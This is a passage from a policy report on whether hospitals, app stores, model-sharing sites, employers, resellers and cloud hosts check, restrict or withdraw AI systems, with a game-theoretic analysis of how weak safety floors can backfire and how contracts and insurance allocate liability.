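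A flag means a scanner found something risky, not that anyone has attacked a user. The most-mentioned flagged model is one Hugging Face made for automated software tests. A model's name in a program also doesn't prove that anyone runs the program. A company might scan its downloads at another stage that leaves no trace in public code, and a search for recurring patterns can easily miss the few careful programmers who wrote their own checks.

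Another limitation of the method affects how much blame the downstream firms deserve. Nguyen and colleagues began with flagged models and looked for people who used them, so someone who saw a warning and chose a different model would not appear in the data. The figures also do not separate programmers who ignored a warning from those who adopted the model before the scanner flagged it. The study provides good evidence that warnings fail to remove dangerous models from the supply chain, but it cannot show what share of people heed them.

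Scanning suits a site of this size because a program can inspect a file using few resources and without knowing what the model is for. But because scanning doesn't take the model's use into account, it leaves most safety questions unanswered. For example, a file with no hidden code can still contain a model that tells a child where to find bleach.

### Hospitals that test on their own patients

Hospitals provide the best evidence of intermediaries that do check. Paige Nong and colleagues (Health Affairs, 2025) used a 2023 survey of American hospitals by their national association to examine how many use predictive models, such as the sepsis alarms discussed earlier, and whether those hospitals evaluate the models on data from their own health system.

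About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from the company that supplies their electronic patient records. Of the hospitals using predictive models, 61% had tested them locally for accuracy, and 44% had tested them for bias, meaning whether they work less well for some groups of patients.

Hospitals were more likely to test models locally if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or had developed models of their own. A hospital that builds models already employs people who can evaluate them, and a large system can share one team of analysts among many sites. A small independent hospital may have nobody to test its models, even though its patients need them to be accurate just as much.

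The US health department's technology office published the next year's survey results in September 2025. The share of hospitals using predictive AI had risen to 71%, and of those hospitals, 82% reported evaluating it for accuracy and 74% for bias. These are big increases for a single year, but some of the rise may reflect how the two analyses count hospitals that evaluate only some of their models. The figures are therefore not enough to conclude that local bias testing almost doubled.

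In the same survey, 86% of hospitals in a health system used predictive AI, compared with only 37% of independent hospitals. So some hospitals that could not have tested a model never used one. Their patients were not exposed to faulty models, but they also missed any benefit from models that work well.

Hospitals reported all these figures themselves. A hospital that ran a careful study of 38,000 stays and one that looked at a single chart from its vendor might both have reported checking accuracy. The survey also did not establish how often hospitals switched off a model after a bad result, which matters most for a gatekeeper. The results may not apply to AI scribes and chatbots, whose output somebody has to read.

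### New York's bias audits

New York City tried to make employers check AI systems through Local Law 144, which it began enforcing in July 2023. The law covers software that substantially helps an employer decide whom to hire or promote. The employer must have an independent auditor examine the tool no more than a year before using it, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool in advance.

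The auditor's main task is to calculate *impact ratios*. Suppose a tool recommends 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women for interviews. The women's impact ratio is their selection rate divided by the men's, or 30% divided by 50%, which is 0.6. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied with the audit rule and may keep using the tool, though the result could help an applicant who sues for discrimination.

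For a 2024 paper, *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

This doesn't show how many of the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools. Others may have decided that the law doesn't cover their software because a human recruiter still makes the final decision. The law leaves that judgement to the employer, and outsiders can see only that no audit is posted, whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". An employer whose audit turned out badly also has an obvious reason to decide that the law never applied to it.

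The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had relied mostly on complaints and had received two in about two years. When auditors phoned the city's information line with test complaints about hiring tools, operators misdirected three-quarters of the calls. Rejected applicants often don't know that software played a part, so few would think to complain.

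The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies. Officials had not used the technical experts available elsewhere in the city government. Employers were required to check their tools and the department was required to check the employers, but neither did much checking.

### Where checking is more common

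One plausible explanation for these differences is that intermediaries check when they have expertise, their own data, and a duty to a person they know. A hospital often has all three, while a marketplace that lists another company's toy has little of any.

| Intermediary | Skill in testing AI | Own data on results | Duty to a known person | Checking on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Varies with size and money | Patient records | Strong | Most users of predictive models report local tests |
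| Employer in New York | Usually little | Good on people hired, poor on people rejected | Legal duty not to discriminate | 18 of 391 published an audit |
| App store | High | Complaints and reviews | Weak | Reviews every app, but misses some obvious violations |
| Model-sharing site | High for file security | Very little | Very weak | Scans files and posts warnings |
| Online toy seller | Little | Returns and reviews | Weak | Removals after outside tests |

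The cases fit the pattern, but the evidence for it is thin. They also differ in many other ways, including how heavily they are regulated and how much harm a mistake would do. They were measured differently too, since hospitals reported their own good conduct while outsiders looked for the app stores' failures. Hospitals would probably look worse if watchdogs tested their AI tools as they test toys, and app stores would all say they review their apps if a survey asked them.

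The comparison among hospitals is more informative, because all hospitals owe their patients a similar duty and hold records on them. The hospitals differed mostly in money and skill, and those with more of these checked more. This suggests that a duty and data are not enough without staff who can analyze the data. But hiring an analyst might not make a hospital check, since well-run hospitals may be more likely both to hire analysts and to test their software.

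New York employers and American city governments are counterexamples to the idea that a duty to identifiable people matters most in whether intermediaries check AI systems. The employers know every applicant by name, must not discriminate and have their own hiring records, yet very few published an audit. The cities buy AI systems to use on their own residents, but some accepted vendor FactSheets that contained no performance results.

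Expertise does not ensure that an intermediary checks effectively. OpenAI had more of it than any hospital, yet outside researchers found rule-breaking replies from more than half of the chatbots they tried in its store. Hugging Face has no relationship with the people whom a downloaded model might harm, but it arranges for scans of an enormous number of files. Low cost probably explains this better than duty does, since software can do the scanning without a person reading any output.

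Publicity also led firms with none of the three advantages to act. Amazon kept selling Miko's robot for more than a year after PIRG's first findings. In March, the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth's *Duckworth, Gillibrand Demand Trump Administration Protect Our Children from Risky, Age-Inappropriate AI* (2026) announced the senators' call for an investigation, but Amazon did not act until the middle of the Christmas shopping season, after the new tests and the coalition's letter. It was no better at judging AI toys than it had been nine days earlier, but other people had done the testing and made the results embarrassing to ignore.

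## Can an intermediary refuse, restrict or withdraw a system?

Once Amazon decided to stop selling AI toys, it only had to take down the listings. A hospital that finds a fault in its AI scribe has more choices, because it also controls how its staff use the product. How much harm either prevents depends on what the measure it takes does, and on whether people can get the same system another way.

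### Controls inside one product

If the hospital learns that its scribe sometimes leaves out drug allergies, it can switch the scribe off or restrict its use. The integrator has similar options and can apply them to all its customers at once.

| Control | Risk it reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Declining the product | All harm from the firm's own use | Use everywhere else, and the faults of whatever the firm buys instead |
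| Narrowing the task | Uses that nobody tested | Faults in the remaining task |
| Removing tools and permissions | Mistakes that turn directly into actions | Wrong text that a person then acts on |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | Bad content that a program can recognise | Omissions, and faults nobody thought to list |
| Human sign-off | Errors a reader can notice | Errors that look right, and readers in a hurry |
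| Logging | Repeated harm, because the cause is easier to find | The first injury |
| Switching off | All further harm from that use | Harm already done, and the loss of a useful product |

Removing permissions is probably the most dependable of the partial measures, because it works even if nobody understands the fault. If the scribe could send prescriptions to the hospital pharmacy, for example, the integrator could remove that ability, and a wrong dose would then stay in a draft until a doctor acted on it.

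A deployer can also limit which models its staff use. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, offers models from several developers, and GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Grok Code Fast 1* (2026) describes settings that let a customer's administrators choose which models employees can use.

The developer controls some of the filters. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, GitHub (2026) told Copilot customers that the model required data retention so that Anthropic could run its safety classifiers, programs that look for dangerous requests and replies. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, announced that a small group of customers could use the same model without those classifiers, under the name Claude Mythos 5. A firm that builds on Fable can add its own filters, but Anthropic decides who may use the model without the built-in ones.

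Several controls together help less than they seem to if they miss the same cases. Suppose a hospital produces 30,000 summaries a year and one in 300 omits an allergy, which makes 100 dangerous summaries. A program that compares each summary with the patient's recorded allergies catches 80 of them. If doctors notice half of the other 20, ten get through. But those 20 omit allergies that patients first mentioned that day, so the doctors have nothing in the record to remind them either. If they notice only two, 18 get through.

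None of these controls repairs the model. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* gives the example of a firm that builds software to summarise doctors' notes. The firm controls clinical validation, fine-tuning, human review and error monitoring, but it cannot easily identify weaknesses inherited from the base model. If a fault affects every use of a model, each integrator has to find and work around it separately. To remove the fault fully, an integrator has to replace the model and test the new one from the beginning.

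### Other routes to the same system

A refusal protects people only if they don't get the product elsewhere, which is why Kraakman's third condition for gatekeeper liability mentions whoever else the wrongdoer could turn to. If a seller with a share *m* of all sales refuses a product, and a fraction *d* of its customers buy it another way, total sales fall by

*m* × (1 − *d*)

If a shop with 20% of a toy's sales refuses to sell it, and 90% of its customers find the toy elsewhere, total sales fall by only 2%. If a seller with 95% of sales refuses, and only 10% of its customers find the toy elsewhere, total sales fall by 85.5%.

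Apple's App Store is much closer to the second case, because most iPhone owners get all their apps there. But Apple has more power over some AI products than others. An app that needs the phone's camera and runs in the background may lose nearly all its users when Apple removes it. A chatbot loses far fewer, because its owner can offer the same service through the phone's browser.

A reseller that refuses to supply a model has less effect than a toy shop that refuses to stock a toy, because the reseller's customers can often open an account with the developer the same day. Refusal has even less effect when the model's weights are open, because anyone with the computers to run it can download a copy. If a cloud host removes an open-weight model from its catalogue, it inconveniences only the customers who can't afford those computers, though for a very large model that may be most of them.

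Deployers have the advantage here. If a hospital rejects an AI scribe, its patients do not seek out the same scribe elsewhere, so *d* is close to zero and the refusal protects them almost completely.

### Few models to choose from

Users may have many routes to one model, but integrators have few leading models to choose from. Cen and colleagues measured concentration with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman index*, the sum of the squares of all the firms' shares. Dividing 1 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same concentration. For publicly reported ties that concern AI models, the index is 0.036 across 1,204 companies, so the ties are as concentrated as if about 28 equal companies held all of them. For chips and computing, the equivalent number is about 18, out of 740 companies.

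An integrator can realistically choose from far fewer than 28 options. A medical scribe needs a model that is accurate enough on medical language, runs on servers where patient data may legally go, and comes from a developer willing to sign a suitable contract. A hospital that switches to a rival scribe may still be using the same model.

A small integrator's threat to drop a leading developer over a safety problem is weak, because the developer would lose only one account, while the integrator would have to rewrite its prompts, repeat its tests and perhaps fine-tune again. An integrator that keeps two models ready can threaten to leave more convincingly, but it has to test everything twice.

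The largest cloud hosts have bargaining power because developers need their computers and access to their customers. But these hosts have often invested in the developers too, and a host that profits from a developer's growth has a reason to keep selling that developer's newest model. Cen and colleagues found public documents describing Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in all 48 months they covered, and an investment tie between Google and Anthropic in 40 of them. Amazon agreed in 2023 to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic.

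### Nineteen days without Fable 5

A developer that runs its model on servers can stop everyone's use of it at once. Anthropic did so three days after it released Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), an export-control order received on 12 June required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, inside or outside the United States. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

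GitHub suspended Fable across all of Copilot the same day. GitLab, which runs a rival platform for software teams, recorded an incident on 13 June, when everyone who tried to use Fable in its AI chat got an error. The workaround, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026), was to select another model by hand. GitLab's engineers then removed Fable from the product.

The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) reports that AWS was still working to bring Fable back to Bedrock, its service for renting models. Some customers who bought through a host therefore apparently waited longer than Anthropic's direct customers.

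Downstream firms suffered little disruption, because Anthropic's other models kept running and hardly anyone can have built a product in three days that worked only with Fable. If the order had covered a model that integrators had relied on for a year, the makers of a medical scribe, for example, might have had to choose overnight between stopping the service and switching to a model they had never tested on a consultation.

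These firms also could not judge whether the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic wrote that the order gave no specific details. It understood that the government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, and replied that the technique had found only minor software flaws, which other public models could find too. GitHub and GitLab presumably knew even less. Lawyers were also unsure of the order's basis. The Harvard Law Review said it was unsettled whether an AI company "exports" anything when a foreigner sends a prompt and gets a reply.

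An integrator would want to know which model might become unavailable next. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the administration had still not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covers. A technology industry source told Axios that customers around the world would find it harder to commit to buying American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

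Amazon, an intermediary, may have helped cause Fable 5's withdrawal. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5* (The State of AI, 2026) attributes the withdrawal to a jailbreak demonstration, a call from Amazon's chief executive to the Treasury Secretary, and the order that followed. The account comes from one small news site, so it needs some caution. If it is right, Amazon stopped far more use by reporting its concern than it could have stopped by itself, because removing Fable from Bedrock would have left the model available on Microsoft's cloud, in Copilot and on Anthropic's own service.

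Developers can also cut off a single customer, as OpenAI did with FoloToy, or withdraw a model for ordinary commercial reasons. In May 2026 GitHub told Copilot customers that it would drop Grok Code Fast 1 because the model's developer was retiring it. Customers had to find a replacement but did not have to remove the old model themselves.

### Checking the buyer

A host may be able to check who is buying a model even if it can't tell whether the model is safe. Checking a customer means establishing its identity, owners, location and stated purpose. This requires company registers, payment details and contracts rather than safety tests, and banks have long experience of doing it.

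A January 2026 US rule on chip exports separates checks on users from checks on the chips. As a condition for a licence, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, requires the company receiving the chips to screen the people who will use them remotely. The applicant must also list remote users who are based, or whose parent company is based, in any of eight countries and territories, including China, Russia and Iran. An independent laboratory tests what the chips can do.

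Companies that rented computing power instead of buying chips long escaped export controls. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that BIS decided in 2009, and repeated in 2014, that supplying computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. A Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could therefore use them in a data centre in another country. BIS (2026) describes its rule of 19 November 2026 as a way to stop companies avoiding the restrictions like this.

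Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre that supplies a large amount of computing to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common older AI chip, has nearly 16,000 units, so about 760 of them reach the threshold.

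The chip seller therefore has to ask about its customer's customers. Avoiding the subject is risky, because American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge. Operators must add up the computing at data centres that work together as one, so two linked sites that each supply 7 million units to Chinese companies together exceed the limit. An operator that starts with European customers and later takes on Chinese ones may need a licence at that point, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already supplied Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence.

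An intermediary can often find the facts that the rule depends on. A company's headquarters is usually public record, although shell companies can hide its ultimate parent. But the check can pass a customer that would build a dangerous system and fail one that wants the chips for something harmless. The rule controls chips rather than models, and it abolished an earlier export category for model weights.

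Broader duties for cloud hosts have made less progress. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists a 2024 proposal to require customer checks as not enacted. According to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026), the current administration has instead applied many such requirements deal by deal.

Individuals are harder to check than companies. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on the nationality of AI users. An employer may already have that information about its staff, but a public app with a million users would have to collect identity documents from all of them.

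### Access that changes hands

A customer that passes every check can still give its access to someone who would fail them. It may share an account or resell the service in breach of its contract, and the host sees only the paying customer. A sudden change in the amount or kind of use can be a warning sign, but a successful app also sends a growing number of requests, on many subjects, for people the host doesn't know. The host can forbid resale in its contract, but it can close only the accounts it finds breaking that rule.

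Authorised resellers create a similar gap if each decides alone. Suppose there are 20 of them, and each independently rejects 90% of the buyers it ought to reject. Such a buyer who tries all 20 has an 88% chance of being accepted by at least one. If every reseller improved to 99%, the chance would still be 18%. A shared list of rejected buyers, like the pharmacists' shared record, would make the later attempts much harder. But a buyer whom one reseller rejected by mistake would then be shut out by all the others too.

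## If the duty sits downstream, does the developer take less care?

When an intermediary does more checking, the developer may do less. If a law requires the maker of an AI medical scribe to test whether it leaves allergies out of its notes, the developer of the underlying model has less reason to run such tests. Benjamin Laufer, writing in Fast Company Middle East, compares this to a food safety rule that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no duty on their suppliers. The suppliers might relax their own controls because they know the restaurants will check the ingredients.

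### A game with two firms

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this worry as a mathematical game. "Safety" here means effort that makes harm less likely or less severe, measured as a single number. The developer moves first and brings the model to safety level b0, at a cost of b0². The integrator then raises the level to b1, at a cost of (b1 − b0)². Because the costs are squared, each further step costs a firm more than the last. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share revenue equal to b1.

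With an even split, the firms earn

developer: ½b1 − b0²

integrator: ½b1 − (b1 − b0)²

The integrator gets half of the revenue its added safety brings in, so it adds safety until the cost of adding more exceeds its share of the extra revenue. It stops at 0.25, however much the developer has invested. The developer can predict this, and the same reasoning leads it to invest 0.25 as well. The product's total safety is 0.50, and each firm earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

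Now suppose a regulator requires the integrator's product, which is already at 0.50, to reach at least 0.49. The rule changes what happens if the developer does nothing. Without it, the integrator would still add only 0.25, and the developer's half of the revenue would be 0.125. With it, the integrator has to reach 0.49 alone or give up the product. The developer then collects 0.245 without spending anything. The integrator pays 0.2401 for safety out of its own 0.245 and keeps 0.0049, which is just enough for it to continue. The product ends up slightly less safe than it was before the rule, an outcome Laufer and colleagues call *backfiring*.

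The table applies their formulas to several other rules, keeping the even split.

| Floor on developer | Floor on integrator | Developer invests | Final safety | Developer earns | Integrator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| None | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
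| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| None | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.50 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A floor below 0.375 on the integrator changes nothing, because half of such a low revenue would be less than the 0.1875 the developer already earns. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety, by as much as a quarter at the bottom of that range.

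A floor at or above 0.50 cannot make the products that reach the market less safe than they would have been without the rule, because the integrator must either meet the floor or drop the product. But the developer may still take less care. With a floor of 0.60, the product is safer than before, but the developer cuts its own investment from 0.25 to about 0.05. It invests just enough to keep the integrator from dropping the product, and the integrator earns nothing.

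With floors of 0.50 and 1.00 on the two firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without any rule. Without a rule, each firm does too little safety work because it pays the full cost of that work but receives only half of the revenue from it. A promise to do more wouldn't help unless a rule made it binding, because the integrator moves last and would profit by breaking its promise, and the developer knows this.

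A floor of 1.00 on the integrator alone produces the same safety as the pair of floors. In this example, the developer's floor changes who does the work and who profits. Without it, the developer earns 0.414 and the integrator earns nothing. Their combined earnings are also lower, because one firm does most of the safety work and each further improvement costs more than the last. A real integrator that earned nothing would probably leave the market at the first unexpected expense.

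### How widely the result holds

In the game about safety alone, the theorem says that some floors below the unregulated level backfire if both firms' costs are quadratic, as here, the floor applies to the integrator, and each firm gets some share of the revenue. With these costs, the range of floors that backfire is 0.125 wide if the firms split the revenue evenly, but only 0.025 wide, from 0.475 to 0.50, if the developer gets a tenth. A developer with a small share invests little to begin with, so it saves little by stopping.

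Letting the firms renegotiate their revenue split once they know the rule doesn't solve the problem. In Laufer and colleagues' own version of the 0.49 example, the firms choose the split that maximises their joint profit. The developer takes 87.75% of the revenue, invests 0.245 and earns about 0.370, while the integrator just breaks even. The developer no longer leaves all the work to the integrator, but the product still ends up at 0.49.

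Laufer and colleagues also study a game in which the firms can invest in performance as well as safety. For this game, the journal version, *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (2026), proves that some floor backfires whenever costs are quadratic and both firms would invest in performance and safety without regulation. A sufficient condition concerns how much the two kinds of work get in each other's way. For each firm, let *p* and *s* be its cost coefficients for performance and safety, let *k* measure the extra cost of doing both together, and let R_p and R_s be the revenue from one unit of each. The condition is

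*k* < min( √(*ps*), *p* × R_s / R_p, *s* × R_p / R_s )

The condition holds if working on both performance and safety doesn't cost so much that the firm would rather give one up. If work on performance makes safety cheaper, *k* is negative and the condition always holds.

So a floor can backfire in a large class of games, though this is not necessarily common or serious. In 49,686 simulated games with varying floors and revenue splits, the floors that backfired fell in a narrow range and reduced safety only modestly, while a wider range of floors left both firms better off. Laufer and colleagues say their theorems prove that such effects can exist, and do not claim to have measured the effect of any actual law.

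### When the integrator cannot repair the model

The game represents safety as a single number, so the integrator can make up for any safety work the developer skips. In practice, the maker of an AI medical scribe can check each summary against the patient's allergy list, but it can't retrain a closed model it reaches only through an API.

Suppose the integrator can add at most 0.30, because the remaining faults lie inside the model. With a floor of 0.49, the developer now has to supply the other 0.19, or the product leaves the market and the developer loses its share of the revenue. The developer still cuts its investment, from 0.25 to 0.19, but it can't cut it to zero. A rule on the integrator therefore puts more pressure on the developer when the integrator can repair less.

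Placing the duty on the integrator gives the developer a reason to take care only if the regulator measures the safety of the finished product. If the law instead requires a test plan and a signed risk assessment, the integrator can supply both while the model still has a fault, and the developer loses no sales by leaving it unfixed.

In practice, the integrator can also make a model less safe, which cannot happen in the game. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that fine-tuning for performance can undo earlier safety work, especially when the weights are open. A safety floor that applies only to the developer would not prevent this.

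### Enforcement, and who pays for safety

The proof that strong floors cannot backfire assumes that every integrator obeys them. Suppose the developer expects the integrator to obey a floor of 0.60 only half the time and otherwise to add its usual 0.25. By the same formulas, the developer's best choice is to invest 0.125. An obedient integrator still reaches 0.60, but a disobedient one reaches only 0.375, and the average is just under 0.49, which is lower than with no rule. The developer has cut back because some integrators will make up the difference, and the customers of the others get a worse product. Few employers published an audit under New York's audit law for hiring software, which suggests that regulators cannot take obedience for granted.

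Another assumption is that customers can see how safe a product is and will pay for it. If they pay nothing for safety, neither firm invests in it without a rule, so safety starts at zero and no floor can reduce it. This probably applies to many harms that fall on outsiders, such as a patient whose hospital chose the scribe on price. A floor is more likely to backfire where customers already reward safety and a regulator sets the legal floor slightly below current practice. Regulators can easily make this mistake, because industry is least likely to oppose a floor at that level.

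The game also leaves out two reasons a developer is less likely to free-ride deliberately. If the developer offers its own chatbot on the same model, neglecting the model would make that chatbot less safe. The developer may also know too little about its customers to predict what they will do, or even to know which safety law applies to the scribe. It could still free-ride unintentionally by assuming that customers do their own testing.

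### A strong rule in one sector

Most developers sell to more than one industry. In the general form of the game, a developer pays for its safety work once and shares revenue with several integrators. Suppose there are three, one medical, one legal and one financial, and each splits its revenue evenly with the developer. The developer's work now earns it revenue from three products, so it invests 0.75 without regulation. Each integrator adds 0.25, bringing all three products to 1.0.

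If a regulator then sets a minimum safety level of 1.2 for the medical product only, the medical integrator will meet it whatever the developer does, so the developer's safety work no longer affects what that product earns. The developer cuts its investment to 0.50. The medical product's safety rises to 1.2, but the legal and financial products fall to 0.75, and average safety drops from 1.0 to 0.9.

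The floor was well above the old level and worked for the product it covered, but the loss appeared in sectors the regulator wasn't watching. Although the size of the effect depends on these invented numbers, the mechanism is a good reason to give the developer its own duty when many sectors share a model. In this example, a floor of 0.75 on the developer would have kept the other two products at 1.0.

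### The case for rules on firms that modify models

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) argue in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that a law covering only developers has the opposite gap. Their paper covers anyone who modifies another firm's model, for example by fine-tuning it or building software around it that extends what it can do. A hospital that uses a finished product unchanged is outside its scope.

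A downstream firm that modifies a model can increase risk by weakening the developer's safeguards or making the model more capable. For example, a developer might train its model to refuse advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and the downstream firm might override that training. A firm that means no harm can also increase risk, because an improvement made for a legitimate purpose can be useful to criminals. The danger is greater when the original model is very capable or its weights are public. If the law covers only the developer, the public can encounter a dangerous version even when the developer has met every requirement.

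Policymakers could directly regulate those who modify AI models, for example by requiring them to test modified models for new dangerous capabilities or to report incidents. These rules could apply only to modifiers likely to raise risk to an unacceptable level. Policymakers could also make developers responsible for limiting what others can do to their models, through safeguards and restrictions on modification. Or they could add no new duties, and instead clarify how ordinary injury law applies to modifiers and publish voluntary guidance.

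Each option has a weakness. Developers can't predict every modification, and if their safeguards fail, a regulator with power only over developers can't act against the firm that caused the problem. Developers might also protect themselves by forbidding harmless changes. Guidance and clearer injury law keep regulation narrow but may not reduce the risk enough.

Williams and colleagues give several reasons to worry about regulating modifiers directly. Modifiers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread around the world and are growing in number, so one set of rules is unlikely to suit them all. They often lack the access or information needed to find the risks they have created. Regulation also tends to burden small firms more than large ones, and could discourage people from adapting models to specialised work that developers lack the time or knowledge to do.

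They recommend guidance for both developers and modifiers now. Any rules on developers should include some duty to limit the risks from modification. Governments should watch how modifiers develop and be ready to place targeted duties on those that can still raise risk to an unacceptable level.

This is compatible with the backfiring result. A duty on modifiers is most useful for harm that only they can cause or prevent, such as harm from removing a safeguard, because the developer could not have done that work. A duty to reach some overall level of safety is riskier because the developer can leave part of its own work to the integrator. For a fine-tuned scribe, a narrow duty might require the modifier to repeat the developer's safety tests after fine-tuning and report any decline, and the developer might have a matching duty to supply the tests.

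### Who finally pays

Liability can restore a developer's reason to be careful if the developer ends up bearing the cost of downstream injuries. The law determines whom the injured person can sue, but contracts largely determine who ultimately pays.

Suppose a fault in a model makes an AI scribe omit a patient's allergy, and the patient wins $2 million from the small company that built the scribe. The company paid the model's developer $60,000 for access over the past year and has $300,000 of its own.

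| Contract and insurance | Developer pays | Integrator or its insurer pays | Patient does not receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer promised full indemnity | $2 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Indemnity capped at a year's fees, integrator fully insured | $60,000 | $1.94 million | Nothing |
| Same cap, insurance excludes AI | $60,000 | $300,000 | $1.64 million |
| No indemnity, insurance excludes AI | Nothing | $300,000 | $1.7 million |

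The developer bears the whole cost of its fault only if it gives a full indemnity. A *liability cap*, a clause that limits how much one firm can owe another, keeps most of that cost from reaching the developer. Software suppliers often set the cap at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months, regardless of how badly the product could hurt someone.

The cap can make it profitable for the developer to leave a fault unfixed. Suppose the same fault leads to five such judgments against five integrators, and the developer could have prevented the $10 million of harm by spending $500,000 to remove the fault. With its liability capped at $60,000 for each judgment, the developer owes at most $300,000, so it saves at least $200,000 by not fixing the fault.

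Developers accept liability from downstream when enough customers insist. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised to protect business customers against certain copyright claims over what their models produce. These promises don't cover injuries to patients, but they show that developers can take back a risk when it puts buyers off. A large hospital chain or records supplier might win a similar promise about injuries. A small scribe company has to accept the standard terms, which may require it to indemnify the developer for claims about the scribe company's product. The scribe company would then have to pay even if the patient sued the developer, unless a statute voids the clause.

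Liability costs can also reach the developer through prices. An integrator that expects to pay for a model's faults should be willing to pay less for that model, so the developer loses revenue even if it is never sued. This works only if integrators know which models cause more injuries and have a good alternative. They usually know little about how models compare on injuries, and only a few leading developers offer good alternatives.

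### Insurers and firms that cannot pay

An insurer could know more than the integrators it covers. If it covers 200 of them, it can see that claims cluster around one model, charge more to firms that use that model, and try to recover its losses from the developer. A developer might ignore a small customer's complaint, but would find it harder to ignore an insurer whose prices were driving customers away.

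Insurers can also decline the risk. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses under which general business liability policies don't cover injuries arising from generative AI. An insurer that uses such a clause doesn't pay for these injuries, so it has no reason to find out which model caused them. An integrator may be able to buy separate cover for AI, and an insurer that sells it has good reason to ask about testing. But a firm that assumes its ordinary policy covers the scribe may not discover the exclusion until a patient sues.

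An uninsured integrator with few assets also has too little reason to be careful. If a scribe has a 1% chance of causing a $2 million injury, the expected harm is $20,000. A company that owns $300,000 can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is $3,000. It would refuse to pay $10,000 for a test that removed the risk, even though the test would prevent $20,000 in expected harm. Economists call such a firm *judgment-proof*. Raising the damages to $20 million wouldn't change its decision.

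The earlier screening calculation therefore depends on what the seller would actually pay, which may be far less than what a court awards. A developer could benefit from selling through many thinly funded companies, since those companies would run out of money before claims reached the developer.

Lawmakers could require integrators in risky trades to carry insurance that covers AI. The insurance would compensate victims, and insurers would again have a reason to inspect. But if insurers refused to offer this cover at a reasonable price, the requirement would shut small integrators out of the market, including careful ones.

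A patient who can sue the developer directly doesn't depend on any of these arrangements. She never signed the contract between the developer and the integrator, so its liability cap doesn't limit what the developer owes her. She would still have to win under the rule for component makers, and the developer holds most of the evidence she would need.

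## What do current laws and courts require of sellers, integrators and deployers?

Where a patient lives determines whom she can sue over a faulty AI scribe, and what the firms that supplied and used it had to do before it harmed her. A law can require an intermediary to check a system's documentation, test the system itself, monitor it in use, or pay for harm afterwards. These duties involve very different amounts of work. A reseller can check a certificate in a few minutes, but testing a scribe for rare omissions can take weeks.

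The table sorts the main rules by what they require and leaves out fines. The last two rows are American proposals. The AI LEAD Act is a bill in the US Senate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* in July 2026 as a model bill for state legislatures.

| Rule, and the firm it covers | Check papers | Check the system | Watch it in use | Pay for harm | Applies from |
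|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: importer or distributor of a high-risk system | Yes | No | No, but must act on what it learns | No | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act: firm that builds, rebrands or substantially modifies a high-risk system | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Same |
| EU AI Act: deployer of a high-risk system | Some must write an assessment | No | Yes | No | Same |
| EU Product Liability Directive: maker or modifier | No | No | No | Yes | 9 December 2026 |
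| EU Product Liability Directive: distributor | No | No | No | Only if it cannot name its supplier | 9 December 2026 |
| UK Consumer Protection Act: retailer | No | No | No | Only if it cannot name its supplier | In force |
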